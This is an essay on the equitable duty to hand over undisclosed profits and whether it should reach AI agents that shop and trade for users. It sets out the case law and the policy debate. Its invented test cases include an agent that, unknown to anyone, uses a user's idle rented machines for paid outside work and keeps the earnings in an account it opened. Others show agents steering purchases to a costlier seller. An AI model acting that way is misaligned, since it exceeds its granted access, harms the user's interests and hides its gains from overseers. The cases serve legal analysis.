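# The strict duty to hand over undisclosed profits, applied to AI agents that act for a user

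## What is a duty to account, and what counts as a side gain by an AI agent?

A duty to account is the legal obligation of a person who acts for someone else to hand over any profit made from that position, unless the other person has agreed to let them keep it. It comes from equity, the branch of English law that gave rise to the trust. Trustees, company directors and many agents, such as solicitors, owe the duty. It is strict, so honesty is no defence, and it applies even if the other person lost nothing. The House of Lords applied this strict duty to company directors in *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942). AI companies now offer software that shops, books and trades for people, and they can receive money from third parties in the process. Whether the duty should extend to that money is an open question.

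An agent acts for a person or organisation, called the principal. A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act for another in a relationship of trust and confidence, and who therefore owes that person undivided loyalty. For example, someone whom a customer has engaged to find a sofa may not pick one to get a payment from its maker. A furniture shop may promote its most profitable sofa, because nobody expects the shop to act in the customer's interest.

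Lord Briggs, writing for the majority in the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), described two rules that go with this loyalty. Under the profit rule, a fiduciary must hand over profits made from the position unless the principal gave informed consent. Under the conflict rule, a fiduciary must avoid situations where personal interest and duty may conflict. American agency law similarly bars an agent from taking material benefits because of the agent's position.

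A fiduciary who must account for a profit has to pay it to the principal, or otherwise treat it as the principal's property. Showing the books is not enough, though the word "account" may suggest that it is. Informed consent means that the principal agreed to let the fiduciary keep the gain after learning all the material facts about it. A client who knows that a broker is collecting commissions but has said nothing has not consented, and the broker still owes the money.

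The principal's claim is also stronger than a claim to a debt. From the moment the profit arrives, the fiduciary holds it on constructive trust, which the law imposes whether or not anyone meant to create a trust and without a judge having to decide later that it would be fair. The fiduciary has legal title to the money, but the principal owns it in equity. If the fiduciary goes bankrupt, the principal can therefore claim the money as their own, so long as it is still traceable, rather than lose it to the fiduciary's creditors.

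An account of profits, also called disgorgement, is based on the gain made, whereas compensation is based on the loss suffered. Suppose a school asks a dealer to buy it a piano. The dealer pays $8,000, which is the lowest price anywhere, and the seller then sends the dealer $500 in thanks. The school has lost nothing, so compensation would be $0, but an account of profits would be $500. If another seller had offered the same piano for $7,200, the school's loss would be $800 and the dealer's gain would still be $500, so the school would do better with compensation. An account of profits is therefore not always the harsher remedy, since the gain may be larger or smaller than the loss.

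Compensation and an account also require different evidence. To assess compensation, a court has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the fiduciary had behaved properly. For an account, it looks at what the fiduciary received and whether that money came from their position.

That last condition matters because fiduciaries have lives and businesses of their own. Lord Briggs gave the example of a director of a car manufacturer who bets on horses out of hours. The director keeps the winnings because they have nothing to do with cars. But a director of a racing stable who bets using what he learns at work has to hand over his winnings unless the company consents. The UK Supreme Court's general test for the link is whether the profit owed its existence "to a significant extent" to property, information or some other advantage that came with the position, or to an activity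 that the conflict rule required the fiduciary to avoid.

### What AI agents do for users

An AI agent runs on the same kind of large language model as a chatbot. A chatbot returns text and waits, while an agent goes on to take steps toward a goal, opening websites, calling other software and keeping information from one session to the next. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of travel. A chatbot can draft an itinerary, but an agent can compare prices across booking sites, weigh them against what it has learned of the user's preferences and willingness to pay, and then buy the tickets with stored payment details.

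Shopping is the most developed use. In April 2025 Amazon introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys from other retailers' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app, and in May 2026 it made this part of a broader assistant, Alexa for Shopping. OpenAI followed in November 2026 with a payment system for its agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), an agent can pay without access to the user's actual card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, after which the card network issues a substitute card number for the agent to use. OpenAI first offered the service to subscribers to one of its paid plans in the United States. It expects users eventually to hand purchases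 over to agents entirely, within limits on spending, category or time.

Agents also trade. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that in September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to millions of its customers, who choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. More than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts under an earlier version meant for technical users, according to 卜's article *睡着觉也能炒股* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. An agent can reach only the money in its dedicated account, and by default it needs the customer's approval before each trade.

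An agent needs access to act for its user. According to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026), the next contest among shopping agents is to persuade people to hand over their passwords, inbox and payment method. Some agents also need live control of a computer, to run code or operate other programs. An agent typically uses the credentials its user has shared, so it looks like the user to the bank or shop. But Cohen (2026) reported in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks agents that try to log in to client accounts. Abdullahi (2026) describes similar restrictions at large banks in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*. Amazon, whose own agent buys from other shops, stops outside agents from buying on its platform.

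An AI agent with a user's payment card, passwords, inbox and computer holds much of what a human fiduciary would hold and has similar opportunities to profit on the side.

### The forms a side gain can take

A side gain is any benefit obtained by acting for a principal that the principal has not agreed to let someone else keep. With an AI agent, the principal is usually the user and the beneficiary is usually the provider, meaning the developer that trains the agent or the deployer that offers it to users. The ordinary price of the service is not a side gain. Robinhood, for example, bills customers at standard rates for most of the models its agents run on, and customers who sign up at those rates have agreed to pay them.

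Commission is the most familiar form. Genasci Smith and colleagues list referral fees, affiliate relationships and revenue-sharing arrangements among the ties that could influence an agent's decisions. The payment need not come from an outsider. In another of their examples, an AI travel agent books a more expensive hotel affiliated with the provider and leaves out cheaper places with better reviews. The benefit there is a sale by an affiliated business, which would not be invoiced as a commission. Constantin, citing CNBC, writes that OpenAI is taking no cut of purchases through its wallet for now. If it later took a percentage from merchants, that percentage would be a side gain unless users had agreed to it knowing the relevant facts.

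A cruder side gain is a price difference that the agent keeps. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), a principal sends a human agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000, bills the full $10,000 and keeps the rest. A shopping service could do the same by charging the user's card more than it pays the merchant. If the principal should have paid only $9,000, the agent's gain and the principal's loss are both $1,000, so compensation and an account of profits come to the same amount.

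The provider of an AI agent can gain from a user's information without the user losing anything. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client suffers no harm. They would apply the same principle to a company that gathers competitive intelligence from the purchases its agent makes for users. An agent may also hold data on what a user is willing to pay for a flight, which would be useful to an airline. Such gains are hard to value in dollars, especially when the provider uses the data to improve its own products and never sells it.

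Entrusted resources can produce income directly. A director who keeps the rent from a building the company owns is plainly liable to pay it over, and Lord Briggs gave this as a case that needs no analysis of cause and effect. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents to the building are the user's computers, cloud storage, software subscriptions and idle cash.

Outside earnings are the hardest side gains to classify. An agent might take paid work, or a reward for signing up to a service, while it was meant to be doing something else for the user. Whether this counts depends on how the earnings are linked to the agent's work for the user, which is also what separates the two betting directors. A provider that sells the same model to other customers is running its own business, and no single user has a claim on the proceeds. If the agent used this user's account, reputation or private information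 to get the work, the earnings look much more like the stable director's winnings.

### Four test cases

Real arrangements combine these features, so it is hard to see what each one contributes. Four invented cases separate them. In all four, the user has not consented to anyone else keeping the gain.

**Case 1, paid steering.** A user asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. Two sellers offer equal items, one at $425 and one at $450. The agent buys the $450 item because its provider has instructed it to favour that seller, who pays the provider $40. The case follows an example by Riedl and Desai with the same limit and prices, in which the agent chooses the more expensive offer because its company has a deal with the seller. The $40 payment is not in their example. Their example is well chosen because the user has so little reason to complain. The item arrived, it cost less than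 the limit, and the user may never learn that the lower offer existed.

A deployer could easily instruct an agent to prefer one shop, because deployers routinely place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user does not normally see, ahead of whatever the user types. Riedl and Desai note that OpenAI's February 2025 model specification ranked the instructions of the platform and the developer above those of the user. An instruction to prefer one shop could therefore prevail over the user's interest in the lower price.

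In **Case 2 (harmless commission)**, the agent buys the best item at the best price, $425, and the seller pays the provider $15. The seller charges everyone $425 whether or not it pays a commission, and the agent would have made the same choice without one, so the user could not have done better.

**Case 3, untaught steering.** The facts are the same as in case 1, including the $450 price and the $40 payment, except that nobody told the agent to favour the more expensive seller. It acquired that preference in training. Riedl and Desai give a similar example, in which an agent shopping for a phonograph passes over the cheaper of two identical machines because the more expensive vendor has a stated commitment to ending animal cruelty, which fits the values the agent acquired in training. The provider receives no money in their example. Case 3 adds the payment so that there is something to hand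 over.

**Case 4, idle computers.** A user rents several machines for a fixed monthly fee and gives an agent full use of them for a software project. Overnight, while the machines are idle, the agent runs paid jobs on them for strangers and earns $30, which goes into an account it opened. The project does not slow down and the rental bill does not change. Nobody at the provider asked for this or knows of it.

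| Case | Gain | User's loss | Who holds the gain | Did any human intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paid steering | $40 | $25 | The provider | Yes, the provider ordered the steering |
| 2. Harmless commission | $15 | $0 | The provider | The provider meant to take the commission; nobody meant to sway the choice |
| 3. Untaught steering | $40 | $25 | The provider | Nobody intended the steering |
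| 4. Idle computers | $30 | $0 | An account the agent opened | No |

The $25 loss in cases 1 and 3 is the difference between the two sellers' prices. A user's lawyer might argue that the loss was $40, because the favoured seller kept only $410 after paying the provider and could have sold the item directly to the user at that price without being worse off. The $25 figure is safer, since nothing shows that the seller would have offered that discount to a customer who came without an agent.

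On those figures, compensation would give the user $25 in cases 1 and 3 and nothing in the other two. An account of profits would give the user $40, $15, $40 and $30 in cases 1 to 4. In case 4 it is not obvious who would have to pay, since software has no legal personality and cannot own the account it opened. It is also unclear whether anyone in these cases is a fiduciary, which has to be settled first. Robinhood maintains that hosting a trading agent is not investment advice, and compares getting suggestions from the agent to asking the internet or a friend.

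Case 1 looks like a bribe, and few people would defend the provider's right to keep the $40. Case 2 looks like ordinary commerce. In case 3, the user is just as badly off as in case 1, but no one appears to have done wrong. In case 4, a machine has made money from something that was going to waste. If a strict duty to account applied, it would treat all four cases alike. Should whoever holds the gain have to surrender it in every case?

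## What did Regal (Hastings) decide, and how strict is the rule today?

Lawyers often trace the profit rule to *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a dispute over the lease of the profits of a market. A trustee held the lease for a child and asked the landlord to renew it for the child's benefit. The landlord refused, and the trustee took a new lease for himself. Nobody proved that he had cheated, and the child could not have had the lease anyway, but the Lord Chancellor, Lord King, ordered him to hand it over along with the profits he had made from it. Lord King admitted that this looked hard on the trustee, who became "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he expected that if trustees could take a lease for themselves when a landlord refused to renew it for a beneficiary, few would manage to get one renewed for the beneficiary.

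A trustee legally owns the property in his care. Company directors don't own the company's property, and they are supposed to take commercial risks, so it was less obvious that they should face the same rule. Some earlier judges had applied it to directors, and *Regal* settled that it does apply to them, even though the directors in that case looked unlucky.

### Two cinemas by the sea

Regal (Hastings) Ltd owned a successful cinema in Hastings, on the south coast of England. In the summer of 1935 its directors wanted to lease two more cinemas nearby, and they were also thinking of selling all three together. The speeches in the House of Lords' *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942) tell what happened next. (The House of Lords was then Britain's highest court.)

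The directors formed a subsidiary to take the lease, with 5,000 shares of £1 each. Regal was to pay £2,000 for 2,000 of them and receive the rest in return for its services, so that the whole benefit of the new cinemas would go to Regal. But the landlord asked the directors to guarantee the rent personally unless the subsidiary had £5,000 of paid-up capital. The directors at first agreed. On 2 October the chairman, Gulliver, objected to the guarantee, and the board decided that Regal could find no more than £2,000 in cash.

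That left a gap of £3,000. To fill it, four of the directors bought 500 shares each, the company's solicitor, Garton, bought another 500 at the directors' request, and Gulliver found outside buyers for the last 500. The subsidiary got its lease on 7 October. On 24 October the shareholders agreed to sell their shares in both companies, at a price of £3 16s 1d for each share in the subsidiary. Everyone who had paid £1 a share three weeks earlier made £2 16s 1d (about £2.80 in decimal) on each one, or £1,402 on 500 shares.

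The buyers, who now controlled Regal, appointed a new board, and Regal sued its five former directors and Garton for the profits. The claim was odd because the buyers stood to benefit from it, though they had just agreed to pay £3 16s 1d a share. Lord Porter, one of the five judges, saw that they would in effect get part of their money back and that this might be "an unexpected windfall", but he thought the principle too important for that to matter.

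Regal lost in the first two courts. The trial judge said that it had to prove either that the directors could and should have bought the shares for Regal, and had caused it a loss by failing to, or that they had made their profit corruptly. He found neither. The Court of Appeal also thought that the claim depended on a duty to get the shares for the company. In its view, that duty ended once the directors had honestly decided that Regal couldn't afford them, and the directors were then free to buy the shares themselves. Their purchase had even helped Regal, because there would have been no lease without their £3,000.

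The House of Lords accepted nearly all of this and still found against the four directors who had bought shares for themselves. In the passage that later judges have quoted most, Lord Russell said that a director is liable simply for having made a profit "in the stated circumstances". Liability doesn't depend on fraud or bad faith, on whether the profit would or should otherwise have gone to the company, or on whether the director had a duty to obtain it for the company. It also doesn't matter whether the director took a risk or meant to help the company, or whether the company ended up better or worse off.

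A company still has to prove only the two things Lord Macmillan identified. The directors must have acted in the course of managing the company, using opportunities and knowledge they had as directors, and they must have made a profit for themselves. Both were true in *Regal*. The directors had argued that they bought the shares as members of the public, but Lord Russell called that a travesty of the facts.

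Gulliver, the chairman whose objection had led to the scheme, owed nothing because he had made no profit. The 500 shares linked to him belonged to two companies, in which he held minority stakes, and to a friend who took his investment advice. They received the sale money, and there was no evidence that either company had passed any of it on to him. Regal's lawyers relied on an earlier case about a director called Coleman, who had earned a secret commission and shared it with his firm. Coleman had to hand over all of it, including his partners' half, because the firm could claim the money only through him. The judges rejected the comparison because Gulliver had never owned the shares or the profit.

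The distinction matters here because an AI agent will usually be in Gulliver's position. In cases 1 to 3, the agent arranges the purchase and the money goes straight to its provider. If the user could claim only against whoever arranged the purchase, they would recover nothing.

Garton made a profit but could keep it because he had bought his shares at the request of his client, Regal, acting through its board. The four directors could not rely on the board's permission, since they would have been giving it to themselves. But Lord Russell pointed out that a resolution of Regal's shareholders would have protected them, even if they had obtained it afterwards. They seem to have held a majority of the shares, so the vote would have been a formality. Because they did not obtain a resolution, they had to pay £1,402 each, plus interest and most of the legal costs.

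### How innocent were the directors?

Most retellings of *Regal* end with honest men losing their reward for rescuing a deal. Nolan (2012), in *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver (1942)*, went back to the court papers, including the two lower courts' judgments, which no law report had printed, and found that the case had been badly argued. Regal's first leading barrister was known for criminal, fraud and libel trials, and presented the claim as one about negligence and corruption. Neither lower court cited any earlier decisions. Regal's lawyers did not base the claim squarely on the duties of a fiduciary until the case reached the House of Lords.

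The papers also show that the directors had more to gain from their own decisions than the speeches suggest. The first decision was who should put up the £3,000. A sister company with the same directors ran a cinema in Eastbourne and might have bought the shares. The directors dismissed the idea because they considered Eastbourne too far away to share a business interest with Hastings, although the towns are 18 miles apart and they were marketing the cinemas in both together at the time. They also never asked a bank to lend Regal the money.

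The split of the sale price was a more serious matter. An earlier bidder had offered £92,500 for the three cinemas, of which £77,500 was for Regal's own cinema and £15,000 for the two leased ones. The final sale used the same split. Any money allocated to the leased cinemas went to the subsidiary's shareholders, who were mostly the directors and their friends, and the rest went to Regal's shareholders. Yet the subsidiary had paid nothing up front for a lease at a full market rent, and had held it for less than three weeks. Nolan can see no way the lease could have become worth £15,000 so quickly except by being sold along with Regal's cinema.

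One director, Harry Bentley, had objected to the split. He was managing the estate of his late father, who had been Regal's majority shareholder. His solicitors wrote that the split would give the directors and Garton a personal advantage that rightly belonged to Regal, and would cause the estate a serious loss. He later dropped the objection on legal advice and bought his 500 shares with the others.

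"Sympathy is wasted on the directors of Regal", Nolan concludes. He shows that the directors were deciding questions on which their own financial interests conflicted with Regal's, and that Regal may well have lost money as a result. *Regal* is therefore a weaker example of a harmless profit than its reputation suggests. But Nolan's evidence doesn't show that the directors were dishonest. The trial judge heard them cross-examined and refused to find fraud, and the Court of Appeal thought the £15,000 figure proper. The House of Lords decided the case on the assumption that they had acted honestly and in Regal's interest, and later courts have had to follow it on that basis.

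### A profit that helped the principal

*Regal* attracted little attention at first. Nolan counted nine citations of it in the 24 years before the House of Lords returned to the subject in *Boardman v Phipps*, decided in late 1966.

Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned a minority stake in a textile company. While acting for the trustees, he learned enough about the company to see that it was badly run and that its assets were worth much more than its share price implied. Someone who took control could release that value. The trust couldn't, because it had no spare money and its terms did not allow it to buy more shares. One of the trustees, an accountant, said he would not have considered buying them under any circumstances. So Boardman and one of the trust's beneficiaries, Tom Phipps, bought nearly all the other shares with their own money. They took control, sold off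 parts of the business and made a large return for every shareholder, including the trust.

Another beneficiary sued, and won by three votes to two. The majority held that Boardman and Phipps had used information and an opportunity that came to them through acting for the trust, and that only the trustees' informed consent could have protected them. Two of the three trustees had gone along with the purchase and the third would very probably have agreed, but nobody had obtained informed consent from all three. However, the court let the two men keep a generous allowance for their work and skill.

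The dissenting judges, Viscount Dilhorne and Lord Upjohn, saw no real conflict of interest. The only conflict anyone suggested was that the trustees might one day have asked Boardman whether to seek a court's permission to buy the shares for the trust. Lord Upjohn thought a fiduciary should be liable only where there was "a real sensible possibility of conflict", and he found none here.

*Boardman* is a better test of the rule than *Regal*, because nothing like the £15,000 split explains its result. Vann (2006) observes in *Causation and Breach of Fiduciary Duty* that the beneficiary who sued could not have shown a loss. The trust made money it would not have made without the two men, and they still had to give up their profit.

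### The challenge of 2025

In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners*, the defendants asked the UK Supreme Court to depart from both decisions. They were much less sympathetic than Boardman. Arkadi Patarkatsishvili, a rich Georgian businessman, had died in 2008. His assets were hidden around the world, and several governments claimed them. An investment firm began tracing and defending the assets for his family while it negotiated a contract for the work. Three men working for the firm and a related partnership decided to get the contract for themselves. Before leaving in 2011, they disparaged the firm and its owner to the family. They then continued the same work, signed their own agreement with the family in 2012 and received their final payment in 2018.

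The trial judge found that the three had resigned in bad faith to take an opportunity that belonged to the firm. She put their net profit at $179 million, let them keep a quarter of it for their work and skill, and ordered them to pay about $134 million plus interest.

On appeal they argued for a but-for test, which courts routinely use to decide whether a wrong caused a loss. Lord Leggatt gave the example of a motorist who hits a pedestrian while driving at 40 miles an hour where the limit is 30. The court asks whether the pedestrian would have been hurt if the motorist had been driving at 30, not if the motorist had stayed at home.

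The three men wanted the Supreme Court to treat profits in the same way, so that a fiduciary could keep any profit he would have made without breaking a duty. They argued that they owed nothing, because they could have resigned before doing anything disloyal and the family would still have hired them. Failing that, they asked to keep half, because the trial judge had found that without any breach the two sides would most likely have agreed to share the profits equally.

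All seven judges dismissed the appeal, but they disagreed about why. Lord Briggs, with three others, rejected the but-for test outright. At present a fiduciary must avoid a conflict of interest unless the principal agrees to it, so if the principal might have agreed, the fiduciary should have asked. Under the but-for test, the fiduciary could go ahead without asking and would have to give up only the profits that he could not show he would have made anyway. Lord Briggs also doubted that many principals would pay for a lawsuit that depended on hypothetical events, most of which the fiduciary would know more about than they did.

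Lord Leggatt thought that the law already contained a but-for test and that the three men had misapplied it. As with the speeding driver, a court asking what would have happened without the breach should change only the conduct that broke the duty. Here that conduct was taking the firm's opportunity. If the three had resigned and not taken the opportunity, they would have earned nothing from it, so they owed the whole profit. The test gives the same result in *Regal* and *Boardman*, since there would have been no profit without the forbidden share purchases. He agreed with Lord Briggs that a fiduciary cannot rely on consent that he never obtained.

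The UK Supreme Court's official summary of *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025) sets out the other two judges' separate reasons. Lord Burrows held that the courts in *Regal* and *Boardman* gave no weight to profits that the defendant might otherwise have made lawfully, and that there were good reasons of principle and policy for this. Lady Rose thought that so large a change was for Parliament, which had put the rules for directors into a statute in 2006 without relaxing them as the three men wanted. The judges also disagreed about whether paying over a profit is a duty in its own right or a remedy for some other wrong.

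The difference between Lord Briggs and Lord Leggatt can be worth a lot of money, as *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005) shows. Two sisters and a hotel manager agreed to buy a hotel and divide any profit on resale equally. The manager claimed to be putting in £500,000 in cash, but £369,000 of that was a secret commission from the seller. The trial judge found that the sisters would still have gone ahead had they known the truth, but would have given him a smaller share. The Court of Appeal still took away his entire share of the resale profit. Lord Leggatt said this was wrong and that the manager should probably have owed only the commission. Lord Briggs left the decision standing.

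The disagreement matters less for the first three test cases, because the gain in each is itself a commission. If the provider in case 2 owed fiduciary duties and argued that the user would happily have let it keep the $15, both judges would reject the argument.

Wilde (2025), in *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule*, argues that the majority mostly rejected the wrong test. The arguments "we could have resigned earlier" and "they would have agreed if we had asked" describe a lawful route that the defendants never took. Wilde calls this a "hypothetically could have" defence and compares it to that of a man who bruises his partner and then says she would have consented to the blow. No criminal court would conclude that he had not caused the bruise. Wilde thinks only the claim to half the profits was a true but-for argument, because it rested on a finding about what probably would have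 happened, and he complains that the majority never considered it separately.

If Wilde is right about that claim, the three men should have kept half of the $179 million and received no further allowance, so they would have paid about $90 million rather than $134 million. He argues persuasively that the majority treated two arguments as one, but it is less clear that the second should have succeeded. As Wilde concedes in a footnote, the trial judge was considering what would have happened if the three had stayed at the firm. Lord Leggatt answered that if they had stayed, the firm would have earned the profits and paid them a share for loyal service. They gave up any claim to such a share when they left and took the business.

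### What still limits the rule

Informed consent is the main defence, but it must come from somebody entitled to give it. A company can also turn down an opportunity, as in *Peso Silver Mines v Cropper* (1966), where the board of a Canadian mining company rejected an investment in good faith. A director later took it up, and the Supreme Court of Canada let him keep the profit. Nolan explains that Peso's board had the power to refuse on the company's behalf, while the board in *Regal* did not because every director had an interest in the decision.

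The profit must also have come from the position. Of Lord Briggs's two directors who bet, the one at the racing stable profits from his position and the one at the car maker doesn't. The same test applies after a fiduciary leaves. A former director may set up a similar business and keep what it earns, as long as he doesn't use information or pursue opportunities that came to him through the old job. Not every later gain counts. In *Rukhadze* the trial judge left out the value of certain investments that the three men had made partly with the money from the family.

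Two older cases show how far the duty extends. In *Aas v Benham* (1891), a partner used information from his partnership to help set up a company in an unrelated line of business. The court let him keep the profit because the partnership had no use for the information in its own trade. In *Shallcross v Oldham* (1862), the master of a ship had authority to carry cargo at the best rate he could get. When he got no suitable offer, he bought a load of coal, paid the shipowner freight to carry it and sold it at the destination. The court made him hand over his profit on the coal because he had no right to use the ship for his own benefit.

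The shipmaster's case is close to case 4. His ship, like the user's rented machines, had no better use at the time. He even paid for the space, whereas the agent paid nothing for the computers. If an AI agent's provider owed the same duty and held the $30, it would be hard to argue that the money was too loosely connected to the job.

Wilde finds the modern version of the test too loose. Lord Briggs described the link as causation in a "protean" sense, meaning that it can take many forms, and added that some profits need no such analysis. A lawyer advising a client would have trouble predicting the result. Lord Briggs conceded that the complaint would have force if the test were only one of "sufficient connection". But he thought that asking whether the profit owed its existence to a significant extent to the position gave enough guidance, and he declined to be more precise in a case that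 did not need it.

Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, has chosen a firmer test, under which a court can take away a fiduciary's profit only if a breach of duty caused it. In *UVJ v UVH* (2020), three brothers were trustees of an estate that held very small stakes in three companies, and they were already directors of all three. They used the estate's votes to support their own reappointment, which they admitted they should not have done without the consent of all the beneficiaries. Two sisters who shared in the estate claimed the pay the brothers received as directors. The court rejected the claim because the majority shareholders would have reappointed the brothers anyway. It reasoned that, without the causation requirement, a trivial breach could cost a fiduciary money that had nothing to do with the breach.

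Lord Briggs agreed with the result but said it did not require a but-for test, because the estate's few votes plainly played no significant part in what happened. It is hard to see how anyone could know that without considering how the vote would have gone if the estate had abstained. Wilde similarly argues that this reasoning amounts to a but-for test.

A provider facing a claim in case 2 could not rely on the Singapore decision by showing that its agent would have picked the same $425 item without a commission. The brothers would have had their pay whether or not they misused the estate's votes, whereas the provider got its $15 commission only because the agent bought from that seller for the user.

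American law covers much of the same ground through separate duties. The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the American Law Institute's summary of American agency law. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Section 8.02 bars an agent from acquiring a material benefit from a third party in connection with what the agent does for the principal, or by using the agent's position. That wording fits the seller's payments in cases 1 to 3. Section 8.05 bars an agent from using the principal's property or confidential information for the agent's own purposes or someone else's, which fits the computers in case 4. An agent can breach either duty even if the principal loses no money, but the principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be a breach.

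In Britain, Parliament has loosened the rule slightly for company directors. The Companies Act 2006 keeps the core of *Regal*: a director may not exploit the company's property, information or opportunities, whether or not the company could have used them itself. But under section 176(4) a director may accept a benefit from a third party if there is no reasonable possibility of a conflict of interest. Nolan regards this exception as a mistake and would rather have made consent easier to obtain. Even if the exception applied to AI agents, it might not cover the commission in case 2, because a payment from a seller to the buyer's agent is an obvious source of conflict, even though it did not sway the agent on that occasion.

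The courts may yet loosen the rule further. Lord Leggatt said he would seriously consider departing from *Regal* and *Boardman* if the fiduciary had acted honestly and in the principal's best interests, had made the principal a profit it could not otherwise have had, and could do so only by investing his own money alongside the principal's. None of that was true in *Rukhadze*. Such an exception would not help the provider in case 2 either, because it risked none of its own money and brought the user no benefit by taking the commission.

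## Why take a profit from someone who was honest and caused no loss?

The dealer who found a school the cheapest piano anywhere and then accepted $500 from the seller did the school no harm. Judges and scholars give four main reasons for taking the $500 anyway. Taking it removes a temptation, spares the school from proving disloyalty, gives the school what its own property or purchases have earned, and holds the dealer to a commitment. A person can accept one reason and reject the others, and the reasons don't all justify the same rule.

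### Removing the temptation

English judges mostly justify the rule as a deterrent. In *Bray v Ford* (1896), Lord Herschell regarded it as based on human nature rather than morality, because a fiduciary with something to gain is in danger of being "swayed by interest rather than by duty". On this view, a court can take an honest person's profit without accusing them of anything.

The argument runs as follows:

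1. People who stand to gain from a decision are liable to favour themselves, sometimes without noticing.
2. They will be less tempted if they know they can't keep the gain.
3. An exception for honest people would bring the temptation back, because most people expect to count as honest.
4. So courts should take the profit every time, even from a fiduciary who was not swayed.

Judges have usually treated the first premise as common knowledge. Some of the better evidence for it comes from a critic of the strict rule, the Yale law professor John Langbein. In *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005), he recalls that undercover investigators in California and New Jersey found evidence in 1992 that staff at Sears car-repair centres were selling customers unnecessary repairs. Sears stopped paying commission at the centres and took a charge of $27 million to settle claims. This is the kind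 of behaviour Lord Herschell had in mind, although the staff were not fiduciaries and one scandal can't show how often commissions distort advice.

The third premise matters most for honest fiduciaries. In *Rukhadze*, the firm's barrister argued in the UK Supreme Court that a fiduciary may deceive himself about whether he is acting honestly, and Lord Burrows adopted the point. Self-deception was also central to Irit Samet's 2008 argument for the rule, *Guarding the Fiduciary's Conscience*, which Lord Briggs cited with approval. If they are right, allowing honesty as a defence would protect many fiduciaries whom the money had influenced, because they would sincerely believe that it hadn't.

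Lord Briggs stressed that the rule aims to make fiduciaries avoid the conflict or ask permission first, not to have them routinely work for nothing. If the principal refuses, they can resign and wait until a new venture would no longer derive from their old position. The defendants in *Rukhadze* suggested that the embarrassment of losing in open court would be enough of a deterrent. Lord Briggs doubted it, partly because many of these disputes go to private arbitration or mediation, where there is no public judgment.

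Lord Leggatt rejected deterrence as a reason for taking profits that a fiduciary would have made anyway. He compared the practice to the execution of Admiral Byng in Voltaire's *Candide*, where the English shoot an admiral from time to time to encourage the others. He argued that if deterrence were a proper aim, it would also justify taking three times the profit, or making fiduciaries pay for losses that would have happened even if they had done their duty.

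Making a fiduciary hand over the profit usually leaves him where he would have been if he had turned it down, whereas triple damages, or a bill for a loss he did not cause, would leave him worse off. Unlike Byng, a fiduciary also has a way out, because he can ask for consent. Lord Leggatt's objection is stronger where the fiduciary could have earned the same money lawfully, because losing all of it then leaves him worse off than if he had acted properly. Matthew Conaglen, whom Lord Burrows quoted at length, replies that the fiduciary had a lawful route and chose not to take it.

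But if courts do no more than take the profit, the second premise holds only for a fiduciary who expects to be caught. A dealer whose secret commissions are discovered only half the time repays those and keeps the rest.

### Does the rule deter useful conduct?

A rule strong enough to stop harmful side deals may also stop helpful ones. If Boardman had known he would have to give up his profit, he might not have bought the textile company's shares, and the trust would have been poorer. Langbein summed up the message to trustees as "Thou shalt not create value for thy trust beneficiary" if you might benefit as well. Lord Leggatt thought the complaint that the rule defeats its own purpose on such facts had force.

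Defenders of the rule reply that Boardman could have asked all three trustees for their informed consent. Lord Burrows said strictness has the benefit of giving fiduciaries a good reason to disclose a profit, since they can't keep it without consent. Defenders also point to the equitable allowance for work, skill and risk, which let Boardman keep part of his profit.

The allowance is a weaker answer because nobody can predict it. Lord Briggs thought this uncertainty made the deterrent more effective. *Accounting for Profits*, a 2025 note in the Cambridge Law Journal, argues that this is unconvincing. Uncertainty may well discourage someone considering a disloyal deal, but it also discourages someone in Boardman's position, who must decide whether to risk his own money before knowing what a judge will let him keep. Even so, the note argues that the Supreme Court would be highly unlikely to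 overrule *Boardman* in a case with a more sympathetic defendant.

Langbein's main objection is that conflicts of interest are everywhere, and people put up with most of them for good reason. For example, a dentist who says that a patient needs a $1,000 gold crown will profit from fitting it. The law allows this conflict and punishes dentists who abuse it. It doesn't remove the conflict by requiring one dentist to diagnose and another to treat, because two sets of appointments and examinations would cost patients more than they would save by avoiding unnecessary crowns.

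American trust law takes the opposite approach. Its "no further inquiry" rule lets a beneficiary cancel a deal in which the trustee had a personal interest, even if the deal was fair. Langbein would let the trustee defend the deal by proving that he entered into it prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest. Courts already consider the beneficiary's best interest when a trustee asks them to approve such a deal in advance, and Langbein questions why they can't do so afterward. He would still ban some conflicts outright, such as athletes betting on their own team's performance.

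A test like Langbein's has since become law for agents acting under a power of attorney. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for American states, provides that an agent who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest "is not liable solely because the agent also benefits". According to an article on the legal site JD Supra, which quotes the provision, this waters down the fiduciary principle.

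The change makes sense for the agents it covers. Someone who grants a power of attorney in case they become unable to manage their own affairs usually names a spouse or a child. That person often stands to inherit, so spending money on the principal's care may reduce what they receive. The principal could avoid this conflict only by choosing someone they trust less.

A seller's commission is different because a provider can decline it. Langbein accepts that the law is often right to discourage conflicts that people can avoid. But a provider that gave up commissions might charge users more for its service.

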